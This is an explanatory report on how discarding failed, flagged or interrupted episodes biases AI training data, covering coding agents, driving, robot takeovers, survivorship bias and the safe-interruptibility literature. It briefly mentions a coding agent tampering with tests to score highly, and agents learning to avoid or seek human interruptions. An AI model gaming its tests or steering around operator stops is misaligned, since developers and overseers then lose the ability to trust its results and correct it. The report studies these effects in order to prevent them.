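# Selection bias from discarding flagged or interrupted episodes in AI training data

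## What gets discarded from training data, and why

AI systems learn largely from records of behaviour, and developers rarely train on every record they hold. They remove runs that failed or that somebody interrupted. Suppose a test car approaches a cyclist too fast, the safety driver brakes, and an engineer later deletes the clip because the car was no longer driving itself when it ended. If engineers delete all such clips, the training set contains only approaches to cyclists that needed no intervention. Statisticians call this selection bias, meaning that the way records get into the sample makes them differ systematically from the situations they are meant to represent.

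In *LaND* (Kahn, Abbeel and Levine, 2020), a person followed a sidewalk robot and switched off its autonomy whenever it hit an obstacle or strayed into a street or driveway. To train one comparison method, which copied the robot's recorded driving, Kahn et al. left out all data within 2 metres of a disengagement. The robot saved a data point every half metre, and the log held 1,926 disengagements in 34,800 points. The four points before each disengagement, when the robot was getting into trouble, could therefore alone make up as much as 22% of the data.

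### From recorded run to trained model

An episode, often called a "trajectory" or "rollout", is one complete run of a system on a task, such as a drive or a coding agent's session from bug report to finished patch. The log stores it as a sequence of states, which describe the situation, and actions, which the system took. Often it also stores rewards, which are numerical scores for how well things went. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. For a language model, the policy is the model itself, the state is the text so far, and the action is the next piece of text.

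Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce recorded actions, such as those of a human driver or a stronger model. Whoever assembles the dataset discards episodes before training begins. In rejection sampling fine-tuning, a common variant for language models, a model attempts each task several times and the developers train on the attempts that succeeded.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the policy produces its own training data. *Belayer* (2026) describes the loop for language-model agents: generate a batch of episodes, compute a reward for each, update the model, and repeat with the updated model. Discarding happens inside this loop, usually between generating an episode and updating on it. The discarding rule can therefore change which episodes the policy generates later, unlike a filter applied to a fixed dataset.

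Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds a stage in which people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions serve as the reward. A content filter can remove a prompt before it gets an answer, a pair of answers before the second model trains on it, or a finished answer during reinforcement learning.

### What raises a flag

A flag is any mark that can cause an episode to drop out of training. The episodes that remain are the survivors.

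For coding agents, the usual flag is a failed test. Together AI's *CoderForge-Preview* (2026) is an open dataset built from 258,134 agent runs on 51,201 programming tasks. The developers kept for training only the 155,144 runs whose final patch passed the tests. Failed runs took 18–28% more steps on average, depending on where the tasks came from, so the filter also selects for short runs. It selects for easy tasks as well. On the largest source of tasks, the agent attempted each task four times and succeeded at least once on 64.9% of them, so about a third of those tasks contributed no runs to the training data.

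Some flags concern how an agent reached its result. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) keeps a run only if the agent completed the task and made no tool call that an automatic rule-checker would have denied. Other flags mark episodes that stopped early because a safety mechanism fired, a person took control (a takeover), the run hit a time or length limit, or a server failed.

Flagging clips for reasons unrelated to safety can still remove dangerous situations. The filter in *WAM-Sim0.1* (2026), a driving simulator learned from video, drops clips with missing frames or faulty exposure. It also drops clips in which the car averages more than 45 km/h, and crowded scenes with more than 20 labelled objects per frame, because motion blur and hidden objects make poor training material. The blur is a real problem, but a driving simulator should also be accurate on fast roads and crowded streets.

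### How much goes

Developers can discard data at several levels, and the choice of level matters about as much as the flag does. The least selective option is to drop a whole task, with every attempt at it. Together AI did this deliberately for tasks that overlapped with its planned test benchmark. It also lost the tasks that were never solved, but only as a by-product.

Dropping whole episodes is standard for coding agents, but it is wasteful. *WEFT* (2026), which builds training data from long chains of tool-use tasks, argues that dropping an episode over one local failure also discards all the successful work before it. Its pipeline discards only the failed attempt, restores the files and conversation to their earlier state, and tries that task again. This saves data, but the finished record no longer shows the agent making mistakes or recovering from them.

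In robot data, the natural unit to keep or discard is a segment of an episode. One training method in *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study of 96 robots, uses only the segments in which a human operator was in control as training targets. This excludes the robot's own actions leading up to a problem from the targets. The method also cuts the first moments of each takeover, because operators hesitate or jerk the controls when they step in.

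The most fine-grained tool is a loss mask, which sets the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) to zero for chosen passages. The model still sees these passages as context but isn't trained to reproduce them. In *RSI-Prime*, Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) combined loss masking with whole-episode filtering. They collected runs in which an agent trains another model, kept those that broke no rules and substantially improved the other model, and then masked the agent's poor decisions within them. About 76% of the agent's messages still counted towards training.

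In RL, masking usually excludes an entire episode from the policy update after the system has generated it. RL for language models often runs the same task several times and compares each run's reward with the group's average. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026) masks runs that exceed a length limit but still counts their rewards in that average, so they affect how training treats the other runs in the group. *ClawGym II* (2026) removes runs with explicit server faults from both the average and the update.

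### Why developers do it

The most common technical reason for discarding a run is broken infrastructure. Coding agents work inside sandboxes, isolated computers that can crash or respond too slowly. In an audit of early runs, the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) found that roughly 16% contained at least one failure caused by the sandbox. Training on those runs as if the agent had failed would teach it to avoid good actions. For this reason, *iCoder-27B* (2026), which encountered compiler crashes and failed graphics processors, masked every run that could not be graded.

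Infrastructure failures do not interrupt episodes at random. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) explains that, in the related setting of agent testing, an agent that struggles runs longer and so has more time to encounter a service interruption. Replacing only the interrupted runs would disproportionately replace the hard ones and raise the score. The study instead discards and reruns the entire block of tasks, including those that finished.

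An agent can also crash the machine it runs on. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) tries to separate these crashes from server failures. It scores a run as zero when the agent's own code caused the crash (an infinite loop, for instance) and drops the run when the server was at fault. The paper acknowledges that this attribution is a heuristic, and that wrongly blaming the server for a crash would make the remaining runs look better than they should.

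A second reason for discarding episodes is that their labels can be wrong. Drivers take over for many reasons, so a takeover doesn't always mean the system made a mistake. *DRARL* (2025), a method for improving driving policies from disengagements, sets aside "casual" disengagements and those for which the policy was not at fault. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses takeovers from production vehicles in three Chinese cities and describes two opposite errors. Some drivers intervene when the car's plan is reasonable, and copying them discourages good manoeuvres. Others intervene too late, and copying them teaches late reactions.

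Developers also discard some data for legal reasons. Together AI checked the licence of every code repository at the exact version each task used, and kept only runs from repositories with permissive licences. Privacy rules similarly exclude recordings that show identifiable people and conversations that contain personal details. These filters aren't meant to improve the model, so it would be odd to judge them by whether they do.

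The reason most relevant to the rest of this report is the fear of teaching the model bad behaviour. There is evidence for this, but the measured harm varies. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) fine-tuned a strong model on 1,181 tasks, with and without filtering out the bad runs. Without the filter, the model's average score across five benchmarks fell from 0.405 to 0.205; with it, the score rose slightly to 0.421. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) trained a weaker model on a stronger model's coding runs and found much less harm. The weaker model initially solved 7.0% of problems. Training on successful runs alone raised this to 30.9%, and adding an equal number of failed runs lowered the result only to 28.5%. Training on failed runs alone still raised it to about 28%.

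A plausible explanation is that a weak student can learn a lot from a strong teacher's failures, since most of the steps are fine, while a strong model retrained on its own unfiltered output has little to gain and could get much worse. Slinko and colleagues also tried keeping the failed runs and masking only the steps that a second model judged harmful. This gave 32.2%, the best result of the set, even though the second model caught only 28% of the harmful steps when checked against human labels. The worry about imitation is therefore reasonable, but addressing it does not necessarily require discarding the whole episode.

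### Wald and the missing aircraft

The standard example of how such filtering affects inference comes from the Second World War. In the popular version, the American military planned to add armour where returning bombers had the most holes, and the statistician Abraham Wald told them to armour the engines instead, because planes hit there had not come back. This kind of selection bias, in which the sample contains only what survived some process of elimination, is called survivorship bias.

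In *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, Casselman found very little support in the sources for the dramatic parts of the story. Wald's memoranda are severely technical and contain no advice on what the military should do. After publishing his doubts, Casselman learned of a later note by Wald's wartime colleague W. Allen Wallis that does support the core of the story. Wallis recalled that the military was inclined to protect the parts of the aircraft that showed the most hits. He also recalled that Wald assumed hits fell evenly over the aircraft and used the missing hits to work out how vulnerable each part was.

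The memoranda show how. Wald (1980), in *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*, a posthumous reprint, takes a hypothetical set of planes for which the chance of surviving any one hit is 0.85. The engines make up 26.9% of the exposed area but only 19.3% of the hits on returning planes. To get the chance of surviving an engine hit, Wald scales the overall figure by the ratio of those shares:

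0.85 × 0.193 / 0.269 ≈ 0.61

The fuselage has 34.6% of the area and 38.6% of the hits, which gives a 0.95 chance of surviving a hit there. An engine hit brings the plane down 39% of the time and a fuselage hit 5% of the time, even though the returning planes have twice as many holes in the fuselage as in the engines.

Wald's inference relied on the holes in the returning planes, the number of planes that had gone out, and a well-grounded assumption about where the hits fell. Developers who discard episodes do not always record how many they ran in total. *Explore More, Drift Less* acknowledges that its training run logged no count of the episodes it dropped, so nobody can tell how large the selection effect was.

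### Complete and censored episodes

Developers have one big advantage over Wald, who could not examine the bombers that were lost. Discarded episodes are often still on disk, though whether that helps depends on what was recorded.

Some discarded episodes are complete, with every step and a verdict, such as a coding run that failed its tests or a finished answer that a content filter rejected. A developer who decides that discarding such an episode was a mistake can put it back and either mask the loss on the bad steps or, in RL, penalise the episode with a low reward.

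A censored episode is one that an intervention cut short, so nobody observed how it would otherwise have ended. When a safety driver brakes near a cyclist, the log does not show whether the car would have hit the cyclist, stopped by itself or swerved. The takeover logs that Ren and colleagues used run from 30 seconds before the intervention to 30 seconds after it, and they include the car's planned path for the next six seconds. But the car replans ten times a second and carries out only the start of each plan, so the logs still lack the consequences of the plan that the driver overruled. Drivers sometimes intervene unnecessarily, so researchers cannot assume that the car would have crashed.

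The type of flag does not always show whether an episode's outcome is known. A run stuck in an infinite loop has in effect failed by the time it times out, but the outcome of a run that hits a length limit a few lines before the answer is unknown. Incomplete records can make episodes even harder to classify. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, recommends logging who was in control at each moment and which action the system had proposed, because otherwise a run that a human rescued can look like one the robot completed alone.

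Putting a censored episode back into the training data is not enough, because the episode shows a dangerous situation ending safely. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) shows the effect on models that generate video of what will happen next on the road. Their usual training data contain almost no collisions, partly because collisions are rare and partly because drivers resolve most conflicts before they escalate. The researchers gave two such models, Vista and GEM, the view from 100 cars half a second before a real crash, along with the path each car took. Vista generated a collision in 9% of cases and GEM in 12%. A third model, trained by the researchers on accident videos as well as routine driving, generated one in 86%. Some of that gap may come from familiarity, since the third model's training accidents came from the same collection as the test scenes, but it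 generated false collisions in only 8% of uneventful clips from that collection. When Vista and GEM generated no crash, it was most often because the car in the video departed from the specified path, for instance by slowing down or stopping, much as a safety driver would have made it do.

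## How discarding changes the data a model sees

Discarding episodes changes how often each kind appears in the training data but leaves the remaining episodes unaltered. A model trained on them learns the changed frequencies as if they were those of the real world. Elementary probability is enough to calculate the change.

### The distribution of survivors

Let h be the history of an episode in progress, meaning every state and action up to and including the current state. The behaviour policy π, the rule that chose the actions in the data, picks action a with probability π(a|h). The environment then moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′|h,a). Let h′ be h extended by a and s′.

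The survival probability S(h) is the chance that an episode with history h ends without a flag, and S(h,a) is that chance after the system then takes action a. Both depend on the behaviour policy, because a careful driver can recover from a situation in which a careless one would be flagged.

Of all the episodes that reach h, a fraction π(a|h) × S(h,a) take action a and go on to survive, while a fraction S(h) survive in total. Dividing the first by the second gives the share of survivors that took action a:

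apparent policy = π(a|h) × S(h,a) / S(h)

The same reasoning, applied to what the environment does next, gives

apparent transition probability = P(s′|h,a) × S(h′) / S(h,a)

If S₀ is the share of all episodes that survive, the frequency of h itself becomes

apparent frequency = P(h) × S(h) / S₀

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves the first and third formulas for training on successful episodes only, where surviving means succeeding.

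According to the first formula, discarding episodes makes an action look more common than it was if the action was safer than the system's usual choice in that situation. The second shows that lucky outcomes look more likely than they were, so the good results of a risky action start to look like its normal results. Under the third, situations that tend to lead to a flag become rarer in the data.

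Suppose a test car approaches a cyclist 1,000 times, braking early in half of them and late in the other half. The cyclist swerves into the lane 20% of the time either way. Early braking always leaves enough room. After late braking, the safety driver takes over in 90 of the 100 swerves, and an engineer deletes those 90 episodes.

That leaves 910 approaches. Late braking falls from 50% of approaches to 45% (410 of 910), a small change in the right direction. The apparent danger of late braking falls much more. The cyclist swerved in only 10 of the 410 remaining late approaches, so the swerve rate appears to be 2.4% after late braking, against 20% after early braking. A model trained on these data would predict that cyclists swerve less often when cars brake late. It would also have very few examples of the situation that matters most, a swerve in front of a car that braked late, whose share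 of the data drops from 10% to 1.1%.

Probabilists call this kind of reweighting a Doob transform. *Self-interacting processes via Doob conditioning* (2025) describes it as a link between a process conditioned on some ending and another process that reaches that ending without conditioning because an extra force acts on it. Iba (2026), in *Finite-State Time-Inhomogeneous Markov Chains Conditioned to Survive*, proves that the transform also describes long survival in processes whose transition probabilities change over time, provided they eventually stabilize. In the cyclist example, the extra force would be something that holds cyclists back whenever a car brakes late. The surviving episodes accurately record traffic with that force, which is absent from the traffic the car has to drive in.

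*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) is a tutorial on choosing actions by assuming a good outcome and inferring what led to it. Levine traces a similar optimism to the change in transition probabilities. The inference implicitly gives the agent some control over its surroundings, which the agent would use to rule out the rare disasters that make an action risky. Levine solves this by holding the transition probabilities at their true values and letting only the policy change.

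Discarding episodes does not distort transitions when each action has only one possible result, because S(h′) then equals S(h,a). This is the case when a language model writes an answer, since choosing a word just adds that word to the text. Discarding can distort transitions for a language-model agent that browses the web or talks to a customer, because the next web page or reply is partly a matter of chance.

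### Armstrong's example

Discarding episodes can distort the data enough to reverse a decision. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) look for ways to stop a learning agent by hand without teaching it to avoid or seek the stops. They warn in a footnote that deleting the interrupted episodes to achieve this is likely to introduce a bias, and refer to a small example of Armstrong's.

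An agent in state s0 chooses between two actions. Action b is worth 1/2 on average. Action a leads to s1, then randomly to s3 or s4, and is worth 1/3 on average, so the agent should choose b. (Both values carry the same one-step discount, which does not affect the comparison.) If an operator stops the agent every time it enters s3 and the developer deletes the whole episode, s1 always leads to s4 in the remaining data. Action a then appears to be worth 2/3, and the agent switches to it.

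Armstrong's values fit an even chance of s3, with a reward of 0, and s4, with a reward of 2/3. Using those numbers, suppose that the agent first collects 1,000 episodes by choosing at random:

- 500 episodes take action b and earn 250 in total, an average of 1/2.
- 250 episodes take action a, reach s3 and earn nothing.
- 250 episodes take action a, reach s4 and earn about 167 in total.

With all episodes included, action a averages 167/500, or 1/3. With the 250 that reached s3 discarded, it averages 167/250, or 2/3. An agent that acts on the averages from the filtered data will choose a every time, so it will enter s3 and be stopped in half of its episodes, twice as often as when it chose at random.

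This can happen even if the developer keeps some s3 episodes. If r of them remain, action a averages 167/(250 + r), which exceeds 1/2 when r is below about 83, so the choice flips once the developer deletes more than two thirds of the s3 episodes. Collecting more data does not help, because the average converges to the wrong value.

The error in an action's apparent value equals the covariance between reward and survival among the episodes that took that action, divided by the share of those episodes that survived. For action a, the covariance is 1/6 and half of the episodes survive, so the error is 1/3. For action b, which never leads to a stop, the error is zero. Discarding therefore favours risky actions over safe ones whenever the flagged episodes would have earned less than the others. The error is negative when flagged episodes earn more, as when a coding agent gets a high score by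 tampering with the tests. Discarding those runs makes tampering look less rewarding, which is usually what the developer wants.

### When pruning is harmless

In some settings, discarding interrupted data removes bias instead of causing it. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) analyses a game in which two agents each choose 0 or 1, without seeing the other's choice, and earn a reward if their choices match. If an operator forces the second agent to choose 1 half of the time, choosing 0 earns the first agent a reward half as often as it otherwise would, and the first agent has no way to tell why. Dropping the steps in which the operator intervened removes the problem.

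El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that this kind of pruning leaves estimates of transitions and rewards unbiased under one main condition. Given the current state and the actions taken, the chance of an interruption must not depend on the next state or the reward. Their model meets this condition because the operator decides whether to interrupt before the environment responds. Pruning then removes the same fraction of every possible outcome, so the proportions of the outcomes stay the same.

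The paper also shows how the estimates go wrong when the condition fails. If interruptions occur only on arrival in one state, pruning steps that lead there makes that state look less likely than it is and every other outcome look more likely. Pruning all of those steps makes the state look unreachable. The comparison method that Kahn and colleagues trained on their sidewalk robot's data has this flaw because it left out the two metres before each disengagement, so whether data was kept depended on what happened next.

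Deleting whole episodes usually breaks the condition, even when the flag satisfies it at every step. Suppose a server has a 1% chance of crashing at each step, whatever the agent is doing. Dropping only the crashed steps would not bias the data. But if the developer deletes every episode that contains a crash, an episode with 10 steps left has a 90% chance of being kept, and one with 100 steps left has a 37% chance. Anything that makes a task longer, such as discovering a second bug, therefore becomes rarer in the data.

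A step stays in the data only if nothing later in the episode raises a flag, and what happens later depends on where the step led. By the survivor formulas, the transition probabilities in the remaining data are therefore correct only if S(h′) is the same for every state that an action can lead to. The stop in Armstrong's example depended only on the current state, s3. If the developer had dropped only the steps after the stop, the moves from s1 to s3 would have stayed in the data and the odds would have remained even.

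Deleting whole episodes is harmless when the reason has nothing to do with their content. If a storage fault destroys 5% of files at random, S is 0.95 everywhere and all three correction factors equal 1. Deleting episodes for a reason settled before the run began is nearly as safe. For example, Together AI dropped every task that overlapped with its planned benchmark. This changed which tasks appeared in its data, but not how the agent appeared to act within the remaining tasks or what appeared to follow from its actions.

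Even when interventions are unrelated to what would have happened next, discarding interrupted visits changes how much data each state contributes. Suppose such interventions occur in 95% of visits to a state, and the system's usual action there leads to a crash 2% of the time. Out of 1,000 visits, 50 remain. The crash rate estimated from them is unbiased, meaning it would be right on average over many such datasets, but there is a 36% chance that any one set of 50 visits contains no crashes.

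For this reason the theorem also requires that the agents keep trying every action in every state, however often the operator steps in. This is a form of coverage, which statisticians call positivity, the condition that every situation that matters has some chance of appearing among the surviving episodes. No correction factor can make up for a lack of coverage, because there is no data on the missing situations to estimate from.

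The theorem also assumes that agents store a separate value for each state and action. A neural network shares parameters across states, so its fit depends on which states appear most often. El Mhamdi and colleagues expect that a network could overfit to the states that interruptions push agents into. They also note that when several stable outcomes are possible, interruptions can lead agents towards one of them, because some actions get more updates than others.

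### When discarding improves the policy

Discarding can also help, because it shifts the apparent policy towards actions that survive more often. A system that imitates the survivors adopts this shift, while one that estimates the value of each action is exposed to the distorted transitions. In Armstrong's example the two would learn opposite lessons from the same 750 surviving episodes:

| Policy | Chooses action a | Average reward if nobody intervenes | Episodes that enter s3 |
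|---|---|---|---|
| Original random choice | 50% | 0.417 | 25% |
| Imitates the survivors | 33% | 0.444 | 17% |
| Picks the action with the higher average among the survivors | 100% | 0.333 | 50% |

Russo proves that the improvement from imitation is general. If a system reproduces the apparent policy exactly, its chance of survival never falls from any state, and the relative increase is at least the squared coefficient of variation of S(h,a). This is the standard deviation of the survival probability across the system's actions, divided by the mean, then squared. In Armstrong's example, the two actions survive 50% and 100% of the time, with a mean of 75% and a standard deviation of 25%. The formula gives one ninth, which matches the rise in survival from 75% to 83%.

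This result explains why fine-tuning language models on successful attempts works. Russo also shows that if the system generates fresh episodes before every update, training the model to imitate the surviving episodes moves it in the same direction as REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, with a reward of 1 for each surviving episode and 0 for each flagged one.

However, the improvement is often small. Since S(h,a) cannot exceed 1, discarding can multiply an action's probability by at most 1/S(h). If only 5% of episodes from some state end in a flag, the safe actions there become at most about 5% more likely. Discarding can eliminate an action that always leads to a flag, but it has little effect on one that only sometimes does. In the cyclist example, imitating the remaining episodes would lower the rate of takeovers from 9% to 8.1%.

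Russo illustrates the limit with two options that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. One round of discarding the failures and imitating the rest closes 1% of the gap between choosing at random and always choosing the better option. Developers can repeat the process, running the updated system each time to collect new episodes. Brun and Sun (2026) prove in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* that, under fairly mild assumptions, the repeated process approaches the best policy available. By their formula, a system facing Russo's two options needs about 230 rounds before it picks the better one 99% of the time.

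The process can choose only among available actions, meaning those that the original policy sometimes took. Brun and Sun also have to leave out states from which the original policy never succeeds, so the policy does not improve in those states. If a safety driver takes over every time a car drifts onto the hard shoulder, the car will never learn to steer back into its lane, however many rounds are run.

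Luck weakens the result because imitation can copy the actions in the surviving episodes but not their good luck. A car that imitates the 910 surviving approaches brakes late 45% of the time, and the cyclist swerves in a fifth of those cases. The car therefore faces a swerve after braking late in 9% of approaches, about eight times the rate in its training data, and any flaw in what it learned about that situation affects its driving eight times as often. Russo's bound on the loss in performance from imperfect imitation grows with the square root of this ratio. For a language model writing text with no outside input, the ratio is 1, so the problem does not arise.

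Luck can also let an episode survive when its actions don't serve the developer's goal. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes a gambling game whose data come from choosing three actions equally often. One action always pays 1. Another is a gamble that pays 1 half of the time and loses 6 otherwise. If only episodes that paid exactly 1 are kept, a third of them took the gamble, and the losing gambles are all discarded. Imitating the kept episodes raises the chance of earning 1 from 1/2 to 5/6, consistent with Russo's theorem, but the average reward is −0.17. More data filtered the same way would not reveal that one action guarantees a 1.

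A stricter filter can make this worse. Russo simulates a choice among 100 options, where 99 give very volatile rewards that average 0.5 and one reliably gives about 0.9. Keeping only episodes above a moderately high reward favours the reliable option. If the threshold is too high, the remaining episodes are mostly lucky draws from the volatile options, and a policy that imitates them does worse than the original policy.

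Discarding therefore works best as policy improvement when the system's actions determine whether an episode is flagged and the flag tracks what the developer cares about. Paster and colleagues prove a related result for systems that learn to reach a chosen outcome by imitating episodes that reached it. Such a system reaches the outcome reliably only if selecting those episodes leaves the transition probabilities unchanged. Their method, ESPER, tries to restore this property by grouping episodes so that the group reveals nothing about the environment's luck. It then labels each episode with its group's average reward, so a lucky gamble gets the same label as an unlucky one. On the puzzle game 2048, where the highest possible average score was 1, ESPER scored 0.81, compared with 0.57 for a system that used each episode's own reward.

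## Imitation learning with takeovers removed or kept

Russo's guarantee that imitating the surviving episodes improves a policy assumes that the new policy copies their actions exactly. Real policies copy imperfectly, and a small error can put a car or a robot arm in a position that no surviving episode shows. Recordings of human takeovers are one of the few sources of data on how to get out of such positions. Developers hesitate to train on these recordings because they also show the system getting into those positions.

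### How small errors compound

Behavioural cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning, in which a policy learns from a fixed set of demonstrations. Suppose a cloned driving policy makes ten decisions a second and, in familiar positions, each decision has a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking the car off course. A 30-second drive contains 300 decisions, so it produces about 0.3 mistakes on average. If the policy needs one second to recover from a mistake, the car is off course for an average of about 3 of the 300 decisions. If the policy never learned to recover and the car stays off course until the drive ends, that average is 41.

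Doubling the drive to a minute raises the first figure to about 6 and the second to 149. Without recovery, the figure grows roughly with the square of the drive's length, because a longer drive brings both more chances of a first mistake and more time for its effects to add up. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved a bound of this kind for cloned policies in 2010.

A year later, Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon published a remedy called DAgger ("dataset aggregation"). The developer runs the learned policy, asks an expert what they would have done in each state it reached, adds the answers to the training data and trains again. The policy then learns what to do in the states its own mistakes lead to. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) summarises the theory as showing that the error then grows in proportion to the episode's length instead of its square.

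DAgger requires a lot of labeling from the expert. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, calculate that a 30-second robot task with 20 commands a second would need 600 corrected commands for every run. People also label badly when they are not fully in control. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, point out that drivers rely on feeling the car respond, and start to overcorrect when it responds to their steering only part of the time or not at all.

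Kelly et al. therefore let the expert watch the policy drive, take over when the situation looks unsafe, and keep control until the car is safe again. The expert's actions during the takeover become new training data. A company that tests its cars with safety drivers already collects such data.

Deleting the intervened episodes throws this data away and, by the survivor formulas, makes near-failure states rarer in the training set.

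### The four parts of an intervened episode

In one task from Mandlekar and colleagues' study, a simulated robot arm puts a coffee pod into a machine. In an episode with an intervention, the arm might pick up the pod without trouble, then approach the slot at a bad angle. When it is about to hit the rim, a human operator takes over, backs the arm off and inserts the pod. The operator then hands back control, and the arm closes the lid.

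The log records exactly when the operator took over, but not when the approach started to go wrong. In *Robot Learning on the Job*, Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022) found that their operator took about two seconds to react, or roughly 15 robot actions. They count the 15 actions before each takeover as the lead-up and everything earlier as normal operation.

Researchers have developed several ways of training on such episodes. Kelly and colleagues' method is HG-DAgger, where HG stands for "human-gated". Mandlekar and colleagues call theirs intervention-weighted regression (IWR), and Liu and colleagues call theirs Sirius. RLIF, by Luo and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning on the same kind of data. The robotics company Physical Intelligence developed RECAP to train a robot model that Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) describe in *π∗0.6*. The methods treat the parts of an episode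 differently:

| Method | Ordinary running | Lead-up | Takeover | After control returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Dropped | Dropped | Copied | Dropped |
| IWR | Copied | Copied | Copied with extra weight | Copied |
| Sirius | Copied with less weight | Dropped | Copied with extra weight | Copied with less weight |
| RLIF | Kept with reward 0 | Last step gets reward −1 | Kept with reward 0 | Kept with reward 0 |
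| RECAP | Labelled good or bad, step by step | Labelled good or bad, step by step | Always labelled good | Labelled good or bad, step by step |

IWR and Sirius both give takeovers half the total weight in training. If takeovers make up 10% of the recorded steps, each takeover step counts five times as much as it would without weighting.

### What the parts are worth

Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a simulated road where the car had to weave between parked vehicles. Every policy started from the same 10,000 expert actions and received about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. The new actions came from takeovers for HG-DAgger and from ordinary expert driving for plain cloning. HG-DAgger learned faster, with fewer collisions and road departures per metre. Takeover actions therefore improved the policy more than the same number of actions from ordinary driving. In the last round, the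 expert could not collect the full 2,000 takeover actions because the policy rarely needed help.

Mandlekar and colleagues found a less favourable result for HG-DAgger on tasks that need more precision. Besides the coffee task, their simulated arm had to pick up a rod and thread it through a ring. Operators first recorded 30 demonstrations of each task. They then collected the same number of additional human-controlled steps either as full demonstrations or as takeovers. The success rates were:

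| Training data | Threading | Coffee machine |
|---|---|---|
| First 30 demonstrations only | 58.0% | 52.0% |
| Plus more full demonstrations | 76.7% | 64.9% |
| Plus takeovers (HG-DAgger) | 75.3% | 69.6% |
| Plus takeovers and the robot's own steps, unweighted | 74.7% | not reported |
| Plus takeovers and the robot's own steps, reweighted (IWR) | 87.3% | 87.5% |

On the threading task, training on takeovers alone worked no better than training on ordinary demonstrations. Mandlekar et al. attribute this to HG-DAgger discarding the robot's own steps. Without those steps, retraining can change the robot's behaviour so much that the new policy makes different mistakes, which the recorded recoveries no longer match. Keeping the steps holds the policy close to its earlier behaviour, so it continues to reach states from which the data show how to recover.

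The figures in the table reflect differences in both training method and data, because each method collected its own data with its own intermediate policies. Mandlekar and colleagues isolated the effect of the training method by training all the methods on the same recordings. On the threading data collected for HG-DAgger, training on only the takeovers gave 75.3% success, adding the robot's own steps gave 80.0%, and reweighting as well gave 87.3%. On the coffee data collected for HG-DAgger, IWR raised success from 69.6% to 85.6%.

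Across the three threading datasets, keeping the robot's own steps added 3 to 5 points, and reweighting added another 1 to 10. The smaller gains could be noise, since each figure averages three training runs and some of these averages have a standard deviation of 6 to 8 points. But each change raised the average on all three datasets, and the combined gain was large on two of them.

Liu and colleagues' experiments support the same conclusion. They varied the share of training weight given to takeovers on two simulated tasks, fitting a nut over a peg and hanging a tool on a hook. Success was highest when takeovers had half the weight. It was lower both when takeovers had their natural share and when training used only demonstrations and takeovers. Liu et al. suggest that the first setting makes too little use of the takeovers and the second leaves too little variety in the training data.

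The same study comes closest to directly testing the deletion of episodes with interventions. A robot that works for months fills up its storage, so Liu and colleagues limited the dataset to 500 episodes, out of more than 3,000 for the nut task and more than 1,600 for the tool task. They compared five rules for choosing which episodes to discard. One discarded the episodes with the most intervention first, on the theory that runs without help contain better behaviour. Another discarded those with the least intervention first.

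Only the second of the five rules matched or beat keeping everything, and it reached a 90% success rate in half the training time. Discarding the most-intervened episodes did worse. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because those episodes contain the most human corrections and cover a wider range of situations, including rare ones.

Two features of the set-up probably helped. The operators brought every run to a successful end, so even an episode with heavy intervention showed the task completed. A single operator supervised each task, so the corrections were more consistent than they would be from a large fleet's drivers.

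Takeovers are also quicker to record than full demonstrations. *Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training*, a 2025 paper on robot demonstrations, compares 60 full demonstrations with a mixture of 20 demonstrations and 40 takeovers. Operators recorded takeovers only where the robot needed help, so the mixture's recordings were shorter on average and took less time to train on.

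### The case for discarding

The main argument against training on intervened episodes is that a policy learns the mistake by copying the moments before a takeover. Liu and colleagues' results support this, since success fell on both simulated tasks when they treated the lead-up as ordinary robot data instead of giving it zero weight. *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025) also notes that IWR has this weakness, because it does nothing to suppress the actions that led to the takeover.

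But this is an argument for dropping only the two seconds before a takeover, not the whole episode. Sirius drops the lead-up and still trains on the recovery, and it outperformed IWR on all four tasks that Liu and colleagues tried, two of them on real robots. It also requires the time of each takeover and an estimate of how quickly people react. A developer who has neither might reasonably delete more.

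The recovery itself may also be poor, as in Luo and colleagues' example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. They measured how much the expert's skill matters by simulating experts of different quality. In one task, a robotic hand had to rotate a pen, and scores were scaled so that 100 matched a reference expert. HG-DAgger scored 73 with an expert that scored about 90, 60 with one that scored about 40, and 29 with one that scored about 10. Plain cloning scored 54, so copying the weakest expert's takeovers was worse than using no takeovers. The same was true on two other tasks. With the weakest expert, HG-DAgger scored 12 on walking and 25 on hopping, while cloning scored 44 and 65. If takeovers are this bad, a developer is right to discard them.

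RLIF learns from when people take over, without copying what they do next. It assumes that people are better at noticing a mistake than at correcting it. The last step before each takeover gets a reward of −1, every other step gets 0, and the policy is trained by reinforcement learning to avoid the negative rewards. With the same three levels of expert, it scored 88, 81 and 64 on the pen task and about 108 each time on the hopping task.

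These scores depend heavily on when the simulated experts intervened. The experts had a separate estimate of how well the robot was doing, and nearly always intervened when, by that estimate, their own action would be better. When interventions came at random, RLIF averaged 35 on the pen task, well below cloning. In the HG-DAgger runs, the experts followed a different rule and intervened when their action differed enough from the robot's, so that comparison doesn't test copying alone.

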